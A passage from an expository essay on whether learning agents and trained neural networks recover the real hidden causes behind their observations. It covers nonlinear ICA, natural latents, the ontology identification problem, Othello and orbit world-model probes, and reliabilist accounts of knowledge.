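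The causal states also depend on what the agent observes. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes them as giving the best predictions of "our observables" while attributing as little structure to the system as possible. If we gave the lamp agent a thermometer, its pasts would form different groups, even though the lamp was the same.

### Heavy for one's height

Agents usually face several hidden causes together. *Independent component analysis* tries to recover such causes, called *sources*, by assuming that they vary independently. For example, when two people speak at once, each of two microphones records a weighted sum of their voices. The recordings determine the voices, except for their order and volume. According to *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), this works for linear mixtures if at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

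The method fails if the mixture can be any smooth, invertible function of the sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that such a mixture can always be separated into independent sources in infinitely many ways. Their construction builds on earlier work by Georges Darmois. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains the construction step by step, and people's heights and weights can illustrate it.

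We can describe people's heights and weights using two independent sources. The first is height, and the second is the percentage of people of the same height who weigh less than the person, which measures how heavy someone is for their height. This percentage is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together determine the person's weight. We could equally have started with weight and used how tall someone is for their weight as the second source. Both pairs fit the data perfectly, and both may be unrelated to the actual causes, such as genes and diet.

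*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, by this reasoning, any observed variable could count as a hidden source. Many other solutions exist, because some ways of reshuffling the values of two independent sources leave them independent. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out that many deep learning models worsen the problem by assuming Gaussian sources, which can't be separated even from some linear mixtures. An agent that finds independent factors behind its sensations therefore has no guarantee that they correspond to separate things in the world.

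### How change narrows the field

Suppose two independent sources, *s*₁ and *s*₂, both follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are then also independent and have the same distribution, so an observer can't tell which pair is the original. If the variance of *s*₁ rises to 4 in the evening, the scaled sum and difference have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, while *s*₁ and *s*₂ still are. An observer who assumes that the sources are always independent can then rule out the sum and difference as the original pair.

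In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) extended this idea to nonlinear mixtures. They divide a recording into segments and train a neural network to tell which segment each moment comes from. The network can do this only by learning how the sources' distributions differ between segments. They prove that, in the simplest case, the last hidden layer then contains a linear mixture of a function of each source, such as its square. Linear component analysis can separate these functions. Squaring loses each source's sign, but the signs can in principle be recovered because the original mixture is invertible.

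Each source is then known except for its name and the direction and spacing of its scale. The construction with heights and weights left much more undetermined, because it could mix the true sources in any number of ways. The remaining choices are like deciding whether to call a temperature *s*₁ or *s*₂ and whether to measure it in degrees or on a scale with uneven steps.

The assumptions are demanding. The way the sources produce the observations must stay the same while the sources change, and there must be as many observed signals as sources. The sources' variances, or similar features, must change in sufficiently different ways, which requires at least one more segment than there are sources. The proof also assumes unlimited data and an ideal network. In simulations with 20 sources, the trained networks identified segments better than chance, but stronger nonlinear mixing made them harder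 to train.

Because the mixture must be invertible, someone who knew the mixing function could calculate the sources exactly from the observations at a single moment. The lamp agent couldn't recover the switch this way even if it knew everything about its sensor, because a bright reading can occur whether the lamp is on or off.

Time can also help identify hidden causes when the distribution stays the same. The long-run proportion of bright readings from the lamp is constant, but each reading is related to the last, and the calculation of the flip rate relied on this. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) emphasises that a changing distribution and dependence over time are separate properties, neither of which implies the other, and reports methods based on each.

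More recent work has added other ways to identify hidden causes, but the basic obstacle remains. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists two: assuming that the mixing function preserves angles, and using data from several environments. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still describes the unrestricted nonlinear problem as "never identifiable" and says that identifiability "has to be bought back with extra structure". An agent generally cannot check that structure from its observations, because the alternatives that the structure rules out would fit the same observations.

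### Changing one thing at a time

Change is especially informative when it affects only one part of the environment. Suppose two hidden switches, A and B, almost always agree. Either A moves B or B moves A, and a record of readings may fit both explanations equally well. If someone forces A into a new position, B will follow only if A controls it.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, define an *intervention* as replacing the rule that governs one variable while leaving the other rules alone. Their learning system gets observations from an undisturbed environment and from several environments with interventions. It looks for hidden variables whose transition rules need only a few changes to explain the differences between environments. They report that in simulations it identified the causal variables and could adapt to a new environment by relearning only the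 rules that had changed.

This is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't prove that the variables it finds are always the right ones. The system also has to learn which variable each intervention affects, so it could still swap the labels of two variables. Richens and Everitt's theorem about distribution shifts avoids this problem because it assumes that the agent is told what has been changed. Lei and colleagues also assume that the link between hidden states and observations stays fixed, which excludes the case where the technician replaced the lamp agent's sensor with a reversed one.

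In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues let an artificial agent learn from experiments. The agent received one of 27 objects, labelled only with a number, chose one of six experiments and predicted the result. Each object had a hidden mass, charge and size, each with three possible values. Two experiments depended only on mass, two only on charge and two only on size. For example, weighing the object and striking it with a fixed momentum both revealed its mass.

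An agent could succeed by memorising all 162 combinations of object and experiment, or by learning three values for each object and the result that each value gives in each experiment. The second method requires only 81 values and 18 rules. The researchers designed their agent so that it could form variables for these values and an observer could find them by examining its internal connections. Agents with identifiable variables generalised noticeably better to new experiences.

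The experiments therefore gave the agent a reason to group weighing with the blow, and to expect an object with a "high" result in one to have a "high" result in the other. The agent did not learn that the variable was mass. Ried and colleagues write that these are variables "which we might identify as" mass, size and charge. Any other property that determined the results of the same two experiments would have led to the same internal variable. The task was also unusually simple, since the results were never random and each experiment depended on only one hidden variable.

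### Finding the dimension of space

An agent can learn more from changes it causes. In *Is there something out there?* (2003), Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal simulated an organism that began with no information about how its sensors and muscles were connected to the world. They asked whether the organism could work out how many dimensions its space had from how its sensations depended on its movements.

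Movements of the body can cancel the effects of movements in the environment. If a cup in front of you shifts to the left, you can restore your view of it by shifting your head to the left, but if the cup changes colour, you can't restore your view by moving. The changes that both the body and the environment can produce therefore provide information about space, rather than about cups or muscles.

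To count these changes, let *a* be the number of independent ways sensations can vary when only the body moves, *e* the number when only the environment changes, and *b* the number when both do. The overlap is *a* + *e* − *b*. If these numbers were 10, 8 and 12, the overlap would be 6. This is the correct number for rigid movements in three-dimensional space, where an object can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. In a flat world the overlap would be 3, for two directions and one axis.

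The organism needs no labels for its sensors because rewiring them in an invertible way would not change any of these counts. In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues took up the same question for a body with several kinds of unknown sensors. All the rivals share the dimension of space, just as they share the number of variables in Kálmán's theorem, but it is a very abstract feature. A perfect simulation of the same dependencies would lead the organism to the same number, and the abstract of the 2003 paper carefully describes the result as the dimension of "what the organism will call physical space".

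Kulak and Garcia Ortiz (2018), in *Representation Learning in Partially Observable Environments using Sensorimotor Prediction*, show that an agent that ignores its own actions can represent very different situations as similar. They trained neural networks to predict the next sensor readings of a simulated robot, which had five distance sensors and turned round whenever it came too close to a wall. Networks without information about the robot's movements represented "a wall is very close" and "there is nothing in sight" as similar states, because the first often led to the second in a single step. Networks with this information distinguished the two, and their prediction errors were about one-seventh as large, even when they had no memory.

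These networks also developed a distinct group of states for corners, although the robot saw corners in less than 1% of the data. Networks that also had memory could use the position of the last wall to distinguish between cases in which the robot saw nothing. Their representations improved predictions of the next reading but were not enough to locate the robot in the room.

### Ghosts and diamonds

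John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the name *The Pointers Problem* for the question of how to connect a model's hidden variables with the world. He asks which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the first model's hidden variables, and what "correspond" would mean.

He arrived at the question by thinking about what people want. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily. That wish is about the friend, not about any evidence the person will see. A machine that tried to fulfil it would have to find something in its model that corresponds to the friend's happiness. It couldn't infer this from the person's choices alone, because those depend only on what the person believes about the friend.

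Some variables in a model correspond to nothing outside it. A person might have detailed expectations about ghosts and care about their happiness, even though ghosts probably don't exist. Wentworth contrasts this with the concept of a tree. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. This is a good reason to think that some hidden variables capture something outside the model, but it doesn't explain how to tell which ones do.

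Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* raises the same difficulty with a simpler goal, making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The article separates two obstacles: we might not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or we might know but be unable to find carbon atoms in the agent's model.

The second obstacle is easiest to see with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every program that could predict its inputs. We know what such a program's output means because it has to match the signal from, say, a camera, but we have no similar way to know what its internal parts stand for. One successful program might simulate every atom in a room, while another might have no parts we could recognise as atoms. Arbital concludes that there is no general rule for finding the diamonds.

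Restricting the programs doesn't solve the problem. An agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts, even after it sees experiments that reveal atomic nuclei. According to Arbital, its simplest available explanation would be an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent would predict the experiments correctly, but "carbon" in its model would refer to parts of a computer that doesn't exist.

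### Variables that another model must contain

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a variable in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a hidden variable that explains everything the two sets have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known, a condition called *mediation*. Wentworth and Lorell examine when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses.

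Her variable must also satisfy *redundancy*, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out its value. A variable that meets both conditions is called a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is an example. Measuring either of two well-separated regions reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no information about the other.

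The proof starts from the fact that everything X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable. Each of them reveals the value of Alice's variable, so they share that value, and Bob's variable must determine it. The condition is also necessary. Once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂, so Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, of X₂ alone.

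Suppose the lamp lights two walls, each with one of the lamp agent's sensors. The sensors are independent given the lamp's state, so mediation holds. But one reading leaves about 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, out of a possible 1 bit, so redundancy fails badly. Bob could suppose that the right sensor partly copies the left, which would explain why they tend to agree. His hidden variable would then be the left reading, and Alice could not reliably work out from it whether the lamp is on.

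If each wall has a hundred sensors, about 90 per wall read "bright" when the lamp is on and about 20 when it is off. The readings from either wall are enough to determine the lamp's state almost with certainty, so the state is very nearly a natural latent. Alice can work out whether the lamp is on from any variable Bob uses to explain the agreement between the walls.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that 500 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias as another 500, and that the two sets are independent once the bias is known. Similarly, an agent that is unsure how often the lamp flips could estimate the rate from either of two long stretches of readings, far apart in time. The flip rate could then be a natural latent over the two stretches, even though the lamp's state at any particular moment is not.

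The theorem allows for small errors, which makes it more useful for real data, but it requires the agents to agree on how to divide the observations and on their probabilities. Many sets of observations also have no natural latent at all. Even when there is one, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to find out which words go with which variables.

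Even a perfect translation between two variables doesn't ensure that they refer to the same thing. With a hundred sensors on each wall, Bob could still believe that there is no lamp and that the right wall copies the left. His hidden variable would be the full set of readings on the left wall. Alice could calculate the lamp's state from those readings, but his variable would refer to sensors, while hers would refer to a lamp.

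### Which lamp?

Suppose two identical rooms contain identical lamps and identical agents, and both agents have learned the right flip rate and sensor probabilities. Their models are the same, so no theorem about which hidden structures fit the observations could show that they refer to different lamps. Yet it seems obvious that each agent's *m* is about the lamp in its own room, if it is about a lamp at all. Identifying a variable, even perfectly, means finding its place in a pattern, but reference also requires a connection with a particular instance of that pattern.

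Causal contact is the obvious candidate for this connection, since each lamp affects only one of the sensors. It also resolves the problem of swapped labels. If an agent stores 1 − *m*, the stored value is high when the lamp is off, so a high value stands for "off" whatever the designer called it. Causal contact also explains why the concept of a ghost has no referent, since people who talk about ghosts have had contact with creaking floors and other people's stories, but presumably not with ghosts.

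Contact alone is less helpful in choosing between the lamp, the switch and the light at the sensor, because all three lie on the same causal path. Interventions like the prankster's could separate them, but the original agent has only one sensor and one number, so it can't develop a separate variable for each.

How the agent uses its number may still favour one referent over another, as with the three agents that received different feedback. But if the agent learns only to predict its readings, its use of the number helps much less in identifying the referent, because any hidden structure that produces the same readings would fit its predictions equally well.

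## What trained networks learn when they learn to predict

Researchers who generate a network's training data know the hidden state behind every observation, so they can compare it with what the network has learned. Most experiments of this kind use a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind large language models, and train it only to predict the next item in a sequence. The network is in much the same position as a lamp agent whose only feedback is its next reading.

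### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Any line of opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the same colour changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, so nothing in its input indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

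After training, the Othello network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that open with C5, about a quarter of possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to work out from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about only 1.7% of squares when it used the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26.2% of squares when the network had random weights, so the probe was not simply working out the board for itself. (Even an error rate of 1.7% per square would mean getting the whole board right only about a third of the time, if the errors were independent.)

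Next, the researchers changed the network's activity until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, whereas unchanged predictions would have averaged 2.68. In another thousand cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the corresponding averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

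This is good evidence that the network uses an internal record of the board. The impossible boards provide especially strong evidence, because the network could not have learned from examples which moves go with them. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the record reaches the third level, where the system uses the information in the record.

It is less clear how to describe what the record stands for. Linear probes for black and white discs were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work well if they instead look for discs belonging to the player about to move and to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so the success of one probe doesn't make the other description false. There was also no physical board, so if the record refers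 to anything, it refers to a position in an abstract game.

The finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

The moves in an Othello game determine the position, but the lamp agent can only estimate the lamp's state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied estimation of this kind in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with three to five hidden states. For every sequence, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden state, as it gives the lamp agent's *m*. The researchers looked for these probabilities in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that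 each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

One process had three hidden states, so each set of probabilities over them is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points that Bayes' rule can produce form a fractal. A linear decoder applied to the 64 numbers in the residual stream reproduced this fractal closely. When the researchers shuffled which point went with which sequence, the decoder placed every sequence at the centre of the triangle, so the match did not result merely from having many numbers to fit.

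Another process produced bits in groups of three. The first two were random, and the third was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. When it is clear where a group begins, a first bit of 0 means the next two will be 00 or 11, and a first bit of 1 means they will be 01 or 10. In both cases the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that kept only its forecast of the next bit would lose information needed to predict the bit after it. The transformer kept this information. Distances between its decoded beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched differences between next-bit forecasts (0.31).

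The experiment therefore counts against the idea that these states are only about the next reading, but they could still be about future readings in general. Like the lamp agent's *m*, these beliefs determine the forecasts in a predictive state representation by a linear formula, so a linear decoder for the beliefs also gives a linear decoder for the forecasts.

Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the decoded beliefs would change the network's predictions, a test the Othello researchers had run with the board. Their work left open whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out something like Bayes' rule.

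*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds the hypothesis that transformers tend to store independent parts of a process separately. For two independent lamps, a network would then keep two numbers, one probability for each lamp. Storing the probabilities of all four combinations would take three numbers, because the four must add up to 1. If the hypothesis is right, it would be easier to tell which part of the network's activity goes with which lamp.

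### Stricter criteria for a world model

Finding a state with a probe is sometimes too easy. Three of the Othello researchers later proposed conditions that a decoded state should meet before anyone calls it a world model. Li and colleagues start by dividing the network in two. The first part turns an input into internal activity, and the second turns this activity into an output. Let *w* be a state of the world, α(*w*) the input that it produces, and *f*₁ the first part of the network. The activity contains a model if there are simple functions *g* and φ such that

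*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

Here φ(*w*) is a simplified description of the world, such as which squares are black, and *g* is the probe. They then add further conditions:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could extract the same description directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could extract it from the output.
- It is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output that varies.

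The Othello board seems to meet all of these conditions. A probe of a random network decodes the board poorly, so the board is not easy to decode from the list of moves alone. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so the predictions do not determine the board. The interventions show that the decoded board affects those predictions.

Other results meet the conditions less well. In Shai and colleagues' process with the triangle, the beliefs are probably not emergent because they correspond closely to the next-token forecasts, although the beliefs in the process with groups of three bits are emergent, since different beliefs can give the same forecast. Li and colleagues doubt that the places and dates decoded from language models meet the first condition, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world. Similarly, a planet's average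 velocity between two observations is the difference between two positions divided by the time, so finding it inside a network that received both positions would mean very little.

Li and colleagues describe their criteria as relatively weak. The criteria can't determine what a state refers to, because the researcher chooses φ. With suitable probes, "this disc is black" and "this disc belongs to the player about to move" could both satisfy the equation.

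### Orbits without gravity

A network could meet these criteria and still ignore the decoded state when it has to learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility by asking whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law later explained the ellipses and also answered questions that Kepler's geometry couldn't, such as how strong the force on a planet is.

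A transformer with 109 million adjustable parameters learned to predict planets' positions by training on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. Its *R*² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet stays where it was.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further) to predict this force. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

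They then fine-tuned it on a much larger set of solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

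The five formulas all describe the answers of one fine-tuned network, and they show that those answers don't follow an inverse-square law. They don't necessarily mean that the network has five laws, because when no short formula fits well, the search can easily return a different one for each sample.

Another objection is that the force on a planet can't be determined from its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one can follow practically the same orbit, although the force on the heavy one is greater. Several details of the experiments weaken this objection. For our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's mass made no difference. In the larger test, the training data included two true forces from every solar system on which they tested the network. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be determined from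 the bodies' movements, and got nearly the same results.

### Telling boards apart

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, based on how a network extrapolates from a few examples. They give every hidden state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. They record its answers for other sequences, and repeat the procedure with new labels until they have 100 fine-tuned networks. Let φ(*x*) be the state that a sequence *x* leads to, and *ŷ*(*x*) a fine-tuned network's answer for it. The two measures are

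respecting state = P(*ŷ*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*ŷ*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

A network that always gave the same answer would respect state perfectly but distinguish nothing, so a good network has to score well on both measures. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The experiments used Othello and a simpler "lattice" world, in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays still along a row of five positions. Before fine-tuning, the networks had all learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The table compares two kinds of network with copies that were fine-tuned without that training. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward.

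| Network and task | Respecting state, without → with training in prediction | Distinguishing state, without → with training in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, lattice | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 |
| LSTM, lattice | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |

Learning to predict Othello moves barely improved the transformer's tendency to treat move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and made it worse at distinguishing different boards. On the lattice, the transformer did worse than the LSTM. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. A recurrent network's design encourages it to update its state at every step and to reuse the same update for sequences of any length. Transformers can learn to track states over sequences of one fixed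 length, but they need much more data to handle several lengths.

The transformer's confusions are systematic. Two Othello boards can differ and still allow the same next moves, and the transformer was worse at distinguishing such boards (a score of 0.458) than boards that allow different moves (0.625). All the other networks showed the same pattern, including on the lattice, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the output board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

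This result may be compatible with Shai and colleagues' finding that a transformer keeps states apart even when they give the same forecast, although the two seem to conflict. In the process with groups of three bits, the distinctions existed across the layers taken together but had disappeared by the final layer, which only has to produce the next forecast. Fine-tuning usually builds on the final layer, so a short period of fine-tuning could miss distinctions that the network still makes in earlier layers.

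Other evidence also suggests that poor extrapolation doesn't mean the state is absent. Vafa and colleagues themselves tested natural questions about the board, such as whether it holds more black discs than white. Training in prediction raised the transformer's accuracy on this question from 75.4% to 95.6%, which would be hard to explain if the network had learned nothing about the board beyond the legal moves. Random labels are also an odd thing to learn, because a person who could see two similar boards clearly might still guess that they have the same label.

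That explanation accounts for the transformer's failure to distinguish different boards, but it accounts less well for the failure to treat identical boards alike. The transformer often gave different answers for two games that led to the same board, so its answers must also have depended on the order of the moves. Vafa and colleagues test how a network learns, whereas the Othello probes test what its activity contains, and both findings can be true of the same network.

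In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some with extra training in predicting the cube's state. The more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a network, the more the network improved under later reinforcement learning. This suggests that probes can find information that matters for later learning, at least in networks trained to represent it.

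### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly put them in order. The best linear decoder recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.86. A network that represents a planet's position this poorly would struggle to calculate its distance from the sun, let alone the force on it.

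Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors in earlier predictions would do less harm. They then varied the *context length*, the number of past positions that a network can use. Two are enough in principle, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

where Δ*t* is the time between observations. In their simulations Δ*t* was 0.2, and a planet at a distance of 1 from the sun had an acceleration of 1. Gravity therefore shifts such a planet's next position by about 0.04 towards the sun.

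They used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Context length | Fit for the force (*R*²) | Fit for the ellipse (*R*²) | Error in predicting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

The network with a short context encoded the force on the planet, as in Newton's theory, and the one with a long context encoded the ellipse of its orbit, as in Kepler's. The long-context network predicted better, so choosing the network with the best predictions would have meant choosing the one that encoded the ellipse. Two slightly inaccurate positions give a poor estimate of a planet's velocity, whereas the errors in a hundred positions largely cancel out when one fits a curve to them.

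The experiment clearly shows two good predictors organising the same data differently, but calling the first "Newtonian" is generous, because the strength of the sun's gravity was the same in every simulation and the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to work out its pull. Each network also encoded the other's quantities fairly well, and Liu and colleagues didn't intervene on the networks to find out which quantities each one used.

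They suggest, while admitting that this is speculation, that a network that had learned the mechanism would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Knocking a planet into a new orbit halfway through a sequence could test this. A network that calculates forces could recover after two observations, while one that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would keep making errors as long as some of those positions came from the old orbit.

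### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that larger networks come to agree, even if data from one world can lead to different internal models. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), the hypothesis is that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they are all approximating the same reality.

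The evidence comes from comparing which inputs different networks represent as similar. For example, if one network represents a picture of a dog as closer to a picture of a wolf than to one of a car, researchers check whether another network does the same. Huh and colleagues found that these similarities matched more closely among larger, better-performing networks.

Some of this agreement may be accidental. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger networks have more opportunities to be similar by chance. According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, correcting for this removes most of the growth in one measure of overall similarity, but not the growth in *neighbour overlap*, which measures how often two networks place the same items closest to a given item. The critics call their more modest hypothesis, that networks converge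 only on such local relations, "Aristotelian".

Two networks can agree on which items are nearest neighbours and still differ greatly in their overall arrangement. Suppose both place dogs next to wolves, cars next to lorries and oaks next to beeches. One might then place the animals near the trees, because both are alive, while the other might place them near the vehicles, because both move. Shi and colleagues make the point more generally by ranking the criteria for agreement by strength. They put the convergence that Huh and colleagues claimed at the top, and the neighbour overlap that supports it near the bottom.

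Landau and Keren raise a different objection, which would apply even if the agreement were complete. Similarity between networks is a kind of covariation, so it faces Fodor's disjunction problem. For example, the three lamp agents that learned from different feedback would score perfectly on every measure of similarity, but if functions help to fix content, their numbers refer to different things.

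Huh and colleagues could reply that they are interested in shared structure, whatever each state refers to. Landau and Keren also consider a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. That would still be an important discovery, but what generates the data includes the people who took the photographs and wrote the text. Networks could converge because those people photograph and describe the world in similar ways.

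### From small networks to large ones

Nearly all the clearest results come from small networks, because a researcher can check a decoded state only if the true state is known. Shai and colleagues used processes with at most five hidden states and three kinds of token. They point out that for natural language, the probabilities of all the hidden states would not fit in the residual stream, so a large model could store them only in compressed form. Their experiments don't show which distinctions the compressed form would keep.

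There is some evidence from larger networks. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) examines a seven-billion-parameter model that controls robots. Probes of the model's internal activity could recover how the robot's surroundings change from one state to the next, and more training made this information easier to recover. The study compared these probes with probes of the model's input, which is close to the test Li and colleagues use for whether a model is learned. It also covers transitions between states, which Li and colleagues' criteria leave out.

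Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of their force test to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. It didn't say that these numbers were forces. In the example they print, the squared distance from the sun is about 728.3 at one labelled position, where the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. At the last position the squared distance is about 656.5. By the inverse-square law, the force there should be

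2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

Anyone who guessed that the numbers were gravitational forces could fill in the whole list this way. Most of the models' answers were poor, which shows that they didn't apply Newton's law to an unlabelled list. They may still have learned the law, since they must have encountered it many times in their training text. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

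The small networks show that near-perfect prediction is possible without using the state a physicist would expect, so good predictions from a large model are weak evidence that it uses any particular hidden state. But they don't show how often large models lack such states. A network trained only to predict orbits doesn't need to represent forces, whereas a large model learns from text in which the same facts help to answer many kinds of question. If a variety of goals favours accurate internal models, as the theorems about agents suggest, large models may be more likely to represent the forces.

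Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have at most *local* world models, which work only for some inputs. A language model might use the inverse-square law when a question mentions gravity, but some rough pattern when the same numbers appear without a label. Whether its internal states refer to forces could then depend on the question's wording.

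## Does tracking an environment amount to knowing it?

Even if the lamp agent's *m* refers to the lamp, the agent may not know that the lamp is on, since it could be right by accident, as it was after the power surge. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that someone can have a justified true belief and still be right only by luck. This undermined the view, held by most philosophers at the time, that a justified true belief counts as knowledge. Several later theories hold that knowledge depends on a reliable connection between the belief and the fact. If one of them is right, an agent that tracks the lamp already meets most of the requirements for knowing whether the lamp is on.

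### Beliefs as thermometer readings

The laws of nature guarantee that a good thermometer in a room at 20°C will read 20°C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, David Armstrong proposed in 1973 that some knowledge works the same way. On his account, a belief not inferred from other beliefs is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through laws of nature. Someone who sees that it is raining can therefore know this without having reasons for the belief.

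The lamp agent can't meet this standard because its sensor sometimes reads "bright" in the dark. It fails Dretske's strict definition of information for the same reason. Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism* is easier to satisfy. In 1979 he proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Perception and memory are reliable, while wishful thinking and hasty generalisation are not.

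For example, two bird-watchers may both correctly believe they have seen a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert matched the bird to what he remembers of the species, but the novice jumped to the conclusion out of excitement, so only the expert's belief is justified. Goldman did not specify what proportion of a process's beliefs must be true for it to count as reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) suggests it is presumably well above half.

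### A working sensor and a stuck one

Robert Nozick took the idea of tracking most literally. On the theory he published in 1981, someone knows that P if P is true, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- If P were false, the person would not believe it.
- If P were true, the person would believe it.

The usual test for *sensitivity*, the first of these, is to imagine the smallest change that would make P false. Suppose the lamp is on, and count any *m* above 0.5 as a belief that it is on, which is a generous threshold. The smallest relevant change is that the switch has just flipped. A working sensor would then read "dark" with probability 0.8. A single dark reading always ends the belief, because it would lower *m* to about 0.47 even after an endless run of bright readings.

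Now suppose the sensor is stuck on "bright". The agent doesn't know this, so *m* settles at about 0.97 and stays there whatever the lamp does.

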